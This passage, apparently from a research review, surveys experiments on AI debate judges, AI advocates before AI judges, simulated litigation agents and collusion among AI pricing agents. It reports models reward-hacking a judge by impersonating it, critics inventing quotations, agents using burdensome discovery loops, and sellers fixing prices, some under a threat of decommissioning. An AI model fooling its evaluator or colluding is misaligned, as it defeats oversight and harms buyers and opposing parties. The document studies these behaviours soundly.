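Carro and colleagues also put their debates before AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. GPT-4o and two Gemini models did not change significantly. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

The researchers suggest that the stronger models had already learned most of the answers in training, so a debate could add little and could still mislead them. The human judges had more to learn. This explanation doesn't apply to Gemma, which had plenty of room to improve but probably couldn't evaluate the arguments.

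Elasky and colleagues looked for a rule to predict when debate helps an AI judge. In their tests, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A critic built on the same model then said whether it agreed and argued its view, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

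Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two. In the two pairings without a benefit, the judges checked much less of the work themselves once a critic had spoken. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge also checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat these two conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

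Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If arbitration worked the same way, most of the value of an opponent would come from its first reply, and the third and fourth exchanges of briefs would mainly add cost. But this critic, unlike a client's representative, was free to agree with the solution, which made it more like a court-appointed expert than opposing counsel.

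AI judges also disagree with one another. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a panel of AI judges scored 60 debates between different models and was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. The researchers chose not to base their main findings on the panel's verdicts.

### Training debaters to win

The original purpose of AI debate was to train models to argue honestly by rewarding them for winning. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found some support for this approach in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Training debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training consultants to persuade produced no such improvement.

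In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) improved the model's instructions without changing the model itself. They ran tournaments between debating strategies, discarded the losers and had a model write variations on the winners. The strategies that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts. In one tournament, though, strategies based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two of 20 rounds of selection.

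The most detailed training experiment comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics and let a weaker AI judge decide its reward. With no opponent, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting text that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. It did so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model's reward kept rising as its accuracy fell.

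The researchers then added a critic, whose reward rose as the judge's belief in the solution fell. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed nearly half of the 4.7-point gap. More importantly for practical use, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued.

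The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. With a weaker judge, even short critiques often contained invented quotations or false claims that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply undid much of the damage, although the replies began to use capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless the rules restrain the players.

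The critic's default prompt described it as an "honest broker" whose duty was to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because attacking earned more reward. A company that rewarded a legal AI for winning cases would create the same incentive, even if the system prompt instructed it to be candid.

Another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, was less reassuring. According to Kenton and colleagues, the set-up was similar and the solver's accuracy also rose, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. The solver could already handle most of the problems before training, which may have left the critic with few real errors to find.

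Courts already have page limits and a right of reply, which are versions of the two rules that helped in DeepMind's experiments. Both may matter more as AI makes long filings easy to produce.

### Copies and unequal opponents

In almost all these experiments, a model debates a copy of itself. The design follows from the original proposal, in which Irving and colleagues compared debate to the self-play that produced strong Go programs, where a player's opponent improves along with it. The 2026 debates by Carro and colleagues and those by Rahman and colleagues used identical models on both sides. Khan and colleagues and Reedi and colleagues also held matches between different debaters, but they measured the judge's accuracy in matches where each debater faced its own copy.

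The finding that more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate verdicts therefore applies when both sides improve together. If only the client upgrades to a more persuasive debater, the contractor cannot count on a more accurate verdict. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical paper, predicts that stronger debaters will win even in situations that favour their weaker opponents.

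In 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash all debated one another on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. When both sides spoke simultaneously, each model argued both positions on every question, so none could benefit from being assigned easier positions. o3 still won more than 70% of the time. In the contest model, with even merits and α = 1, a 70% win rate corresponds to a cost advantage of about 2.3 to 1.

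However, on any given question, the judge chose the same answer in about 85% of its verdicts, regardless of which models were arguing. The stronger debater seems to have gained most of its advantage on the minority of questions where arguments could change the judge's answer. Because the questions had no known answers, the experiment can't show whether o3's extra wins made the judge's verdicts less accurate.

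The same study tested what happens when a model argues against its own view. Before the debates, the researchers recorded the answer each model consistently gave to each question. All four models were more persuasive when they defended that answer. But when another model compared individual arguments, it rated those for the opposite answer as clearer and more relevant.

This could slightly favour the party with the better case. If the client's AI system would itself conclude that the contractor is right, it may defend the client a little less persuasively. But when the model's opinion is mistaken, the effect would favour the wrong party.

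The matches between different debaters in the two reading-comprehension studies used questions with known answers, and each debater argued both the correct and the incorrect side. In Khan and colleagues' matches, the most persuasive debaters were comparatively better at arguing for the correct answer than for the incorrect one, which suggests that being right helps a debater somewhat. Reedi and colleagues averaged the results for the two sides. The accuracy figures in both studies come from debates between copies of the same system, so they don't show how often a judge is right when a stronger system defends the false answer against a weaker one defending the true answer. A contractor with a sound claim would face that situation if it could only afford a weaker AI representative than its opponent's.

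Another experiment on problems with known answers varied the debaters' effort instead of their ability. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write dozens of solutions to each problem and dozens of critiques of each solution. The researchers then picked the solutions and critiques that did best with a weaker AI judge, and they could strengthen either side separately by picking from a larger sample.

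When there was no critic, picking the solution the judge liked best made answers to programming problems less accurate. Adding a single ordinary critique reversed this effect, and using the best of ten critiques instead made no measurable difference to accuracy. If this carried over to litigation, having an opponent would matter far more than how hard the opponent worked, and much of what parties spend trying to outdo each other would be wasted.

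It is too early to rely on that, partly because the main comparison used only 28 questions, too few to detect small effects of a better critic. The solver could also choose its answer, so extra effort often led it to a correct one, whereas a client's representative has to defend the client's position however many drafts it writes. A further round of rebuttal helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

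In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) describe DeepDebater, a system of AI agents built for American policy debate. In this school competition, one team proposes a government policy and the other attacks it, both quoting published evidence. The agents search more than three million evidence extracts and criticise one another's drafts. DeepDebater won 17 of 20 rounds against human-written cases, nine of ten when attacking the policy and eight of ten when defending it.

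An AI judge scored those rounds. Two other AI judges reviewed the same transcripts and gave DeepDebater win rates of 80% and 83%, although 83% isn't a whole number of wins out of 20. Five experienced coaches also preferred its work, rating its arguments 4.3 out of 5 for quality and human-written ones 3.7, but they compared only three of each. Humans contributed only a written opening case to the 20 rounds, so a live team might have done better. Policy debates also have no correct answer, so a high win rate is evidence only of persuasive skill.

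### From online participants to courts

If the results of Rahman and colleagues held for the roof dispute, replacing one-sided advocacy with debate would raise the judge's accuracy from 60% to 70%. A contractor with a sound claim to $100,000 would then recover $10,000 more on average, before costs. The prediction is most plausible when one side currently says almost nothing, because these experiments compare two advocates with one. They provide much less support for improving an already competent advocate.

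Real cases may be harder to judge than the experimental ones. Parties tend to settle when they agree on the likely outcome, so in the disputes that reach a judge, both sides more often have a plausible case. Many legal questions also have no agreed answer to measure accuracy against.

The judges differ as well. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' experiment spent about eleven minutes on a session, while a court judge may spend days on a case, has legal training and can order a party to produce a document. These advantages should help, but the judge may also have to read hundreds of pages, and an experiment with 100-word turns can't show how well people follow a debate that long. The debaters couldn't lose a licence or be punished by a court for a false statement, so they may have lied more freely than a supervised representative would.

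The poor results on science questions may understate how much debate would help an AI arbitrator. Claude Sonnet 4 already knew many of those answers, but a model is unlikely to have learned in training who ordered extra work on a particular warehouse. An AI judge in that dispute would start without knowing the answer, like the AI judges in the hidden-text experiments, which did benefit from debate. It would still be susceptible to long submissions and invented quotations, and checking each quotation against the original document would fix only the second problem.

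## Experiments with AI advocates in legal disputes

When a legal question has no agreed answer, researchers can't score a judge's accuracy as they did in most of the debate experiments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) instead measures how often an AI judge decides for the better advocate, whichever side they argue. Its results are the most direct evidence so far on persuadability, the exponent α in the contest model.

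### Measuring persuadability

Suttle and Lillis used 15 appeals on which the original judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A dissent suggests that competent lawyers could decide the case either way, so advocacy could affect the outcome. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. They wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, covering both sides of every case. For half of these, the model received only the facts and the legal question. For the other half, it also received a summary of the real lawyers' arguments.

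In each trial, an AI judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, always from two different advocates, and then named a winner. The researchers tested 20 judge set-ups in about 24,000 trials. Chance decided which side each advocate represented, so a judge unaffected by advocacy would let each of them win about half the time. Persuadability is the distance from that half:

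persuadability = |first advocate's wins − second advocate's wins| / (2 × number of trials)

A judge scores 0.25 if one advocate wins 75% of the time, and the maximum score is 0.5. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more persuasive advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time on average. In the most unequal pair, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the more persuasive advocate won 63% to 91% of the time.

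The lowest averages partly reflect chance. Each pair of advocates met only about 100 times before each judge under each condition, and the formula counts chance differences in either direction, so a judge that decided at random would score about 0.04. Still, every set-up showed a statistically significant effect.

The table gives Suttle and Lillis's results for each judge. The first figure in each cell is for the version that reasoned more before answering and the second for the version that reasoned less. The win rates come from trials in which the advocates had not seen the original arguments.

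| Judge | Better advocate wins, average pair | Better advocate wins, most unequal pair | Verdict changes when the sides swap order | Judge drops its first view after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% / 63% | 73% / 79% | 18% / 16% | 11% / 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 61% / 61% | 67% / 66% | 11% / 11% | 7% / 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% / 62% | 72% / 73% | 17% / 14% | 17% / 19% |
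| DeepSeek 3.1 | 69% / 69% | 87% / 90% | 24% / 16% | 74% / 76% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% / 65% | 82% / 78% | 26% / 20% | 93% / 81% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% / 63% | 82% / 76% | 22% / 23% | 44% / 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70% / 65% | 85% / 80% | 27% / 26% | 82% / 77% |
| GPT-5 nano | 64% / 59% | 72% / 63% | 31% / 58% | 70% / 82% |
| Mistral Small | 61% / 62% | 72% / 72% | 38% / 35% | 86% / 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62% / 62% | 71% / 71% | 31% / 28% | 72% / 81% |

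The choice of judge can matter a lot to the weaker side. In the most unequal pair, the better advocate's odds of winning were about 2 to 1 with Gemini 3 Pro as judge and almost 9 to 1 with the version of DeepSeek that reasoned less. If the merits are even, the contest model would need an α about three times as high for DeepSeek as for Gemini to produce that difference. In the earlier example, where the client's pages cost a third as much as the contractor's, cutting α from 1 to a third would raise the contractor's chance of winning an even case from 25% to 41%. The comparison between judges is rough because it pools cases in which a judge strongly favored one side with cases in which it favored neither.

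### Firm judges and confused ones

The contest model, in which the ideal judge ignores advocacy, leaves out what judges learn from the parties. A judge whom no argument could persuade would have decided the roof claim before hearing it. Suttle and Lillis connect this to the legal principle that both sides deserve a hearing, which would be meaningless if nothing they said could affect the decision. At the other extreme, a judge who always sides with the more skilful advocate favours whoever can afford that advocate. Suttle and Lillis don't say how persuadable a judge should be, which they regard as a political question.

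A judge can score low because it judges independently or because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score, but when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides, it changed its verdict in 58% of trials, making it no more stable than a coin toss. Gemini changed its verdict in only 11%. The two models looked similarly hard to persuade on the main measure, but only Gemini seems to have held a consistent view of the case.

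Some verdicts change after a swap only because the judge is inconsistent. When Gemini 3.1 Pro with more reasoning decided a case without any arguments, it gave its most common answer 92% of the time. Two runs of a judge that consistent could disagree in up to 15% of trials even if nothing changed between them, so the 11% of trials in which its verdict changed after a swap are no evidence that order mattered. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning, the same calculation gives at most 6%, but its verdict changed in 18% of trials.

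Seven of the 20 set-ups were consistently biased by reading order, with five favouring the side they read second and two the side they read first. Mistral Small chose the first side only 35% of the time. The second speaker also had an advantage in the AI debates on moral dilemmas. An operator can remove much of this bias by running each case in both orders, which costs little with software, and sending it to a human if the verdicts differ.

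The last column of the table shows what happens when only one side argues. The judge first decided a case without arguments, then read GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result in a fresh conversation. The large closed models changed their answer in 7% to 19% of trials, while most of the others did so in at least 70%. This matters for small debt claims, where the defendant often files nothing. A court or company that chose a cheap model to decide such claims would probably get a judge easily swayed by the only party to appear.

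The result also depended on whether the judge could see its own earlier answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 55% to 66% of trials when the argument came as a reply to that earlier answer, compared with 11% to 18% when the earlier answer wasn't shown. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that models develop when they are trained to be helpful. Sycophancy would make it risky to show the losing party an AI judge's provisional decision and invite a response, especially if the winner had no chance to answer.

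### Legal content or presentation

Suttle and Lillis tested whether better advocates won because they raised points that the judge would otherwise have missed, which would make their advantage less worrying. They had each advocate argue against itself, with one version having seen the real lawyers' points and the other not. Averaged across four judges, the informed version won 61% of the time for GPT-4o and 54% for GPT-5.1, so knowing the points helped, particularly for GPT-4o, the weaker advocate.

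Showing all the advocates the real lawyers' points didn't close the gap between them. The better advocate in the most unequal pair still won 66% to 91% of the time, much the same as before. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from how an advocate uses a point after finding it. That could be sound legal reasoning or mere fluency, and the experiment can't separate the two.

In 34 of 40 comparisons, the judges were less persuadable in the Irish cases than in the American ones, even though models know less Irish law and might be expected to rely more on the advocates there. Suttle and Lillis take this as a sign that legal substance matters, since advocates and judges have more of it to work with in American law. But with only five cases per country, the Irish cases may simply have been more one-sided.

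Making more arguments helped with some AI judges and hurt with others. The advocate with more separate arguments won 59% of the time when the judge was Qwen3-8B with reasoning, but 43% when it was Gemini 3 Pro with less reasoning. A party that knew which model would judge its brief could adjust the number of arguments to suit that model, for reasons unrelated to its claim.

Two law graduates then compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected from guessing. The graduates and the AI judges all rated GPT-5.1 highest overall. The AI judges also consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. A law firm that tests its briefs on an AI judge may therefore be improving qualities that human readers don't value.

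Nobody has run the same experiment on human judges, so it is unclear whether AI judges are more persuadable than the people they might assist. The closest comparison tested the effect of sympathy for a party, not skill in arguing. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the appeal differed in whether the defendant was remorseful or defiant, which was legally irrelevant, and in whether the precedent favoured the conviction or the defendant. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. The human judges were more lenient towards the remorseful defendant and gave the precedent less weight.

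Posner and Saran hesitate to call GPT-4o the better judge because law students in the earlier experiment had behaved more like it. The model's resistance to sympathy may also depend on its instructions. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) gave AI jurors political views and personal backgrounds, and they were more lenient towards defendants whose background matched their own. Emotional statements could backfire because the jurors might treat them as signs of guilt.

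### Agents that learn to litigate

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates a lawsuit in which AI agents can win by wearing the other side down with cost and delay, whereas an advocate before Suttle and Lillis's judges could win only by argument.

The plaintiff's and the defendant's agents choose from 13 moves. An agent can request documents, object to a request, ask the court to compel a reply or to penalise the other side, file a motion or respond to one, and confer with the opponent. It can also offer a settlement, seek a different court, start a separate proceeding such as a bankruptcy, cite a legal authority, withdraw or do nothing. A program then applies the procedural rules. It charges costs, adds to a party's "burden" and sometimes blocks certain moves temporarily. For example, if the defendant files for bankruptcy, the program blocks motions and document requests for 60 turns.

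The judge in *LegalSim* is a set of probabilities and does not read arguments. The permissive judge has a 65% grant rate and a 25% tendency to impose sanctions (penalties for abusive conduct), compared with 35% and 70% for the strict judge.

In its general form, the reward adds up the opponent's costs, the delay achieved and a bonus for the outcome, then subtracts any sanctions. The formula that Badhe actually used for training was simpler:

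reward per turn = 0.20 × rise in opponent's burden − 0.01 × rise in own cost − 0.01 × rise in own burden

Winning the case then added 5 points, and losing subtracted 5. Adding 25 units to the opponent's burden was therefore worth as much as the bonus for winning. An agent also gained by imposing one unit of burden on its opponent even if this added as many as 20 units to its own.

Badhe compared four kinds of agent. The first followed hand-written rules, and the second used GPT-4o to choose each move. The third learned which general tactic to use, such as delay, then used GPT-4o to choose a move that fit the tactic. The fourth was trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by the reward, in 300 practice cases against the rule-based agent.

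The main tactic that Badhe reports is a loop of document requests. In one case, the plaintiff's agent conferred with its opponent and requested files from ten people. It then offered to settle for $100,000, before requesting files from twelve more people and then eight more. The defendant's agent asked for protection and kept responding. Each request was moderate enough to avoid a sanction, but together they raised the defendant's costs and pressured it to settle. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan worry about this behaviour in real discovery.

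Badhe describes such tactics as emergent, meaning that nobody programmed them in, but that is hard to accept for most of the agents. Burdening the opponent directly earned reward, and the tactic-learning agent had "delay" and "burden the opponent" among the tactics it could choose. GPT-4o's instructions gave a bankruptcy filing as an example of a good move for causing delay. Another example was citing a section of the tax code that, in the simulated tax rules, extended a block on collection by three turns. The experiment shows that agents will use loopholes when someone points them out and rewards their use. It provides much less evidence that agents trying only to win would find them.

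Burdening the opponent was also a poor way to win. Badhe scored each side's conduct with a weighted sum of the opponent's fees relative to its own, the opponent's burden relative to its own, settlement offers made with a weak case, and compliance with the rules, and flagged any score of at least 0.6 as exploitative. The hand-written rules averaged 23 to 25 and GPT-4o 10 to 11, while the two learning agents averaged about 1. Yet the reinforcement-learning agent won 74% of its cases, counting a settlement as half a win, and the hand-written rules won 25%. The high share of flagged cases is weak evidence of exploitation, because two evenly matched sides with equal fees and equally heavy burdens would score close to 0.6.

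Even the ranking of the agents is uncertain. In a league where every agent played every other, the reinforcement-learning agent had an advantage only over the agent that followed hand-written rules, which it had trained against. Its overall rating in the league was almost as low as that agent's.

The figures Badhe reports don't support the paper's claim that stricter sanctions reliably reduced exploitative behaviour. As the judge's tendency to impose sanctions rose from 0.10 to 0.90, the average score went from 24.6 to 25.7, a difference well within the margin of error. The tactic-learning agent's score fell from 1.18 before the permissive judge to 0.90 before the strict one, but this could also be chance. Two of the four agents never learned from experience, and Badhe froze the reinforcement-learning agent before testing it, so three of the four couldn't learn that the penalties had changed.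 A law firm's agent could keep learning which requests a particular judge tolerates, so sanctions might influence it more.

Badhe also wrote rules for patent, immigration and corporate disputes, but the main results use the default bankruptcy rules, so they can't show which kind of procedure is easiest to abuse. Badhe did not compare the simulation with real cases either, and acknowledges this as a central limitation.

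### Simulated courtrooms

Other researchers have simulated whole trials, mostly Chinese ones, with language models playing the judge and the parties' representatives. *AgentCourt* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) ran 1,000 civil cases between lawyer agents built on GPT-4o-mini. After each case, the agents recorded useful laws, precedents and tactics, including tactics their opponent had used. On 124 multiple-choice questions about courtroom exchanges, an agent scored 52.4% without this experience and 64.5% with it. An agent that could only search the case database scored 58.1%, which is eight fewer correct answers than the experienced agent.

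Practice may have helped the models even if competition did not. In *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, Kim (2026) trained one legal model to withstand an opponent's attacks and a similar model without an opponent. An independent AI judge preferred the first model's arguments 28 times and the second's 29 times, with nine ties. Training against a stronger opponent also led to an even split, 32 to 32. These samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit. An early advantage of 29% on 18 cases disappeared when Kim extended the test to 29 cases.

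In *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), agents acted out criminal trials, and the researchers compared the outcomes with the real ones. Simulating the trial instead of deciding directly from the file raised accuracy on whether the sentence included probation from 50.5% to 73% across 200 cases. Three legal experts also compared simulated transcripts with those of 20 real trials, without being told which was which. They preferred the simulated prosecutor and defence lawyer overall in all 20 cases and the simulated judge in 19.

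The agents were not necessarily better lawyers. In one case, the real defence lawyer accepted the prosecution's proposed sentence and asked for probation, while the simulated one argued at length for a shorter sentence. The longer argument looks better in a transcript, but the brief request may have served the client just as well. In another case, the simulated prosecutor asked leading questions, and the judge accepted evidence without the proper checks. A real court might have to deal with such errors on appeal.

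A transcript can be convincing even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. *LawThinker* (2026) criticises legal simulations for aiming at plausible outcomes or dialogue while leaving most of the intermediate reasoning unchecked. The AI scorer in *LegalWorld* (2026) checks, among other things, whether an agent's position stays consistent with its role. A lawyer agent that never concedes a false claim could get full marks on that criterion. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues simulate questions from United States Supreme Court justices and try to avoid this problem by assessing realism and usefulness for training separately.

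An AI scorer may also miss the same errors as the system it scores. In *AgentCourt*, GPT-4o-mini played the lawyers and the judge, drafted the multiple-choice questions and did the automated scoring, although human lawyers revised the questions and rated 40 cases. In the main test of *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model Kimi-K2.5 wrote the judgments and then scored them against the real ones. Simulating the trial raised the average score only from 5.11 to 5.19. The gains were larger when other models wrote the judgments, from 4.68 to 5.03 for DeepSeek and from 4.98 to 5.31 for GLM.

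These simulations also leave out much of what the parties would fight over. Chen, Li and colleagues gave their judge the facts that the real court had established. In the roof dispute, that would mean telling the judge at the outset whether the site manager ordered the extra work. When they removed those facts, the score on a set of 30 cases fell from 5.47 to 4.95.

Chen, Li and colleagues tested unequal representation by strengthening one side's instructions in the same 30 cases. The score, which measures agreement with the real judgment, was 5.47 with the original instructions, 5.82 with a stronger plaintiff and 4.91 with a stronger defendant. They suggest that a clear statement of the claim helps the judge organise the decision. But if the plaintiffs won most of the real cases, any push towards the plaintiff would raise the score. The experiment therefore suggests that unequal advocates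 can shift an AI judge's decision, but it can't show whether a stronger plaintiff makes that decision more accurate.

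## Experiments on collusion and escalation between rival agents

Most experiments on AI bargainers and advocates set two agents against each other and measure who wins. But agents that meet repeatedly may gain more by competing less hard. If rival bidders' agents do this, the buyer pays more, whereas opposing agents in a lawsuit that go easy on each other or drag out the case harm their own clients. Nearly all the experiments study sellers and bidders, so there is much more evidence about harm to buyers than about harm to the agents' own clients.

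### When collusion can last

Suppose the agents of two roofing contractors bid every month for a client's repairs, and each contractor earns $20,000 a month while both agents quote high. If one agent undercuts the other, its contractor earns $30,000 that month. The other agent then stops cooperating, and each contractor earns $10,000 a month from then on. The contractor whose agent undercut gains $10,000 once and loses $10,000 every month afterwards.

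Whether that is worthwhile depends on the discount factor δ, which is how much a dollar next month is worth today. It also reflects the chance that the two never bid against each other again. Quoting high forever is at least as good as undercutting if:

collusive profit/(1 − δ) ≥ deviation profit + δ × competitive profit/(1 − δ)

Rearranging gives the condition for collusion:

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit)/(deviation profit − competitive profit)

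For the two contractors, the threshold discount factor is (30 − 20)/(30 − 10) = 0.5. At exactly 0.5, keeping the high price and cutting it are both worth $40,000 in today's money. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prove the condition for two sellers who abandon the high price for good after any cut. A business that expects to keep bidding and can borrow at 1% a month has a discount factor of about 0.99, so impatience alone will rarely prevent collusion.

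Poor information is a more likely obstacle to collusion. If a contractor notices only some of its rival's price cuts, the rival can undercut it more safely. Keppo and colleagues show that this raises the threshold for collusion. In the example, it rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if the contractor notices half the cuts, and to 0.91 if it notices one in ten. A public body that publishes every bid to prevent corruption may therefore also help bidders collude, by making price cuts easier to detect.

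The condition shows when collusion could last, but not whether agents will collude. Two very patient contractors could also compete every month, because neither would gain by quoting high alone. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) make this point about the theory in general in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, which is why researchers need experiments.

### From learning programs to language models

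The best-known early experiment, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues in 2020, used simple programs that learned to set prices by trial and error. Without communicating, the programs settled on prices above the competitive level, at which each seller's price is its best response to the others' prices. When one program cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and then both returned to the high price.

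Some evidence also comes from real markets. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The stations chose whether to adopt the software, so other differences between them could explain part of the rise. The software was also not a language model.

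The 2020 programs needed long and costly training before they colluded. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would collude without it. Two agents built on GPT-4 each set a price in 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales, profits and notes to itself. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit, and their instructions did not mention cooperation. With a production cost of 1, the competitive price is about 1.47, and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit is about 1.92.

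The researchers compared two sets of instructions, neither of which mentioned collusion. The first repeated the goal of long-run profit and told the agent not to undermine profitability. The second included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged 1.69 under the second set and were higher under the first, which brought the sellers close to the profit of a single monopolist.

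Fish and colleagues also rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so concern about them is probably one cause among several. When they repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices still averaged about 1.79. They report similar results in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, which are the mirror image of a sealed tender.

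In theory, impatient sellers shouldn't collude. Fish and colleagues told some agents that profit now is always better than profit later, and the average price hardly changed (1.685 compared with 1.689). But Keppo and colleagues, using a model based on DeepSeek-R1, found a large effect. Two agents with a stated discount factor of 0.95 priced 22% above the competitive level, two with a discount factor of zero priced at that level, and one of each priced 10% above it. The results probably differ because the instructions did. A discount factor of zero means ignoring the future entirely, whereas a seller who merely prefers to be paid sooner can still have a factor well above the threshold for collusion.

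### More sellers and different models

A buyer might hope to prevent collusion by inviting more bidders. Keppo and colleagues tested markets with two to five patient agents. They compared every price with the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The last column of the table corrects for this using the same demand formula.

| Sellers | Final price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Above the competitive price for that number of sellers |
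|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Collusion became harder with more sellers. Four agents took more than twice as long as two to settle on a price, and five had not settled after 1,000 rounds. But Keppo and colleagues' conclusion that five sellers returned almost to competitive pricing depends on using the two-seller benchmark. Against the corrected benchmark, buyers were still paying about 15% too much.

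The increase over the competitive price fell from 22% to 7% when only one of the two sellers could see its rival's past prices, as the theory predicts. It was almost unchanged, at 21%, when a larger model was paired with a smaller one. The larger model tended to set the high price and the smaller one followed it.

Lee tested models from different providers in markets with four sellers, using each provider's cheapest model set to minimal reasoning. Four copies of Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, four copies of Gemini 72% and four copies of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT captured none because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers. Markets that mixed two models were not reliably more competitive than single-model markets. Those that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than the single-model markets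 of the two models involved. Only the market with one seller from each provider was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

In the mixed markets, Gemini pushed prices up but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it and took more of the sales. An investigator who looks for the bidder with the highest profit could therefore miss the one that raised the price.

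How a firm sets up its agent also affects pricing. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full record of rivals' prices and chose a new price every round. Agents moved towards competitive prices when they saw only a summary of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds. Two construction firms using the same model and instructions could therefore bid differently in a tender if one gives its agent the full bidding history and the other provides only a monthly summary.

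### Auctions and messages between sellers

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) put five selling agents and five buying agents in a market for metal. Sellers valued each lot at $80 and buyers valued it at $100. In each of 30 rounds, a trade took place when a buyer's bid reached a seller's asking price. When sellers could message one another, they mentioned coordination more often in their written reasoning, and their asking prices were higher and closer together.

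The effect on actual trades was less clear. The average price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and the margins of error overlap. Sellers who could send messages earned less in total, $451 compared with $613, probably because their high asking prices lost them sales, though this difference could also be due to chance. An average slightly above $90, which the researchers treat as the competitive price, is weak evidence of collusion because, with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would clear the market.

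Pressure from the sellers' own side had a much larger effect. When some sellers received a message from their chief executive that they would be decommissioned unless they maintained healthy profit margins, the average price rose to $96.26. Without this threat, a warning that a regulator was monitoring their messages lowered the average price to $86.24. With both messages, it was $96.16. A contractor that threatens its bidding agent over margins may lead the agent to collude, even if the contractor never asked for collusion and the agent knows it is being monitored.

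Other experiments found more explicit agreements. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, reports that agents with a message channel set price floors and took turns at profitable trades. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight agents with identical costs competed to sell goods. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched one another's public prices to the penny when they did not.

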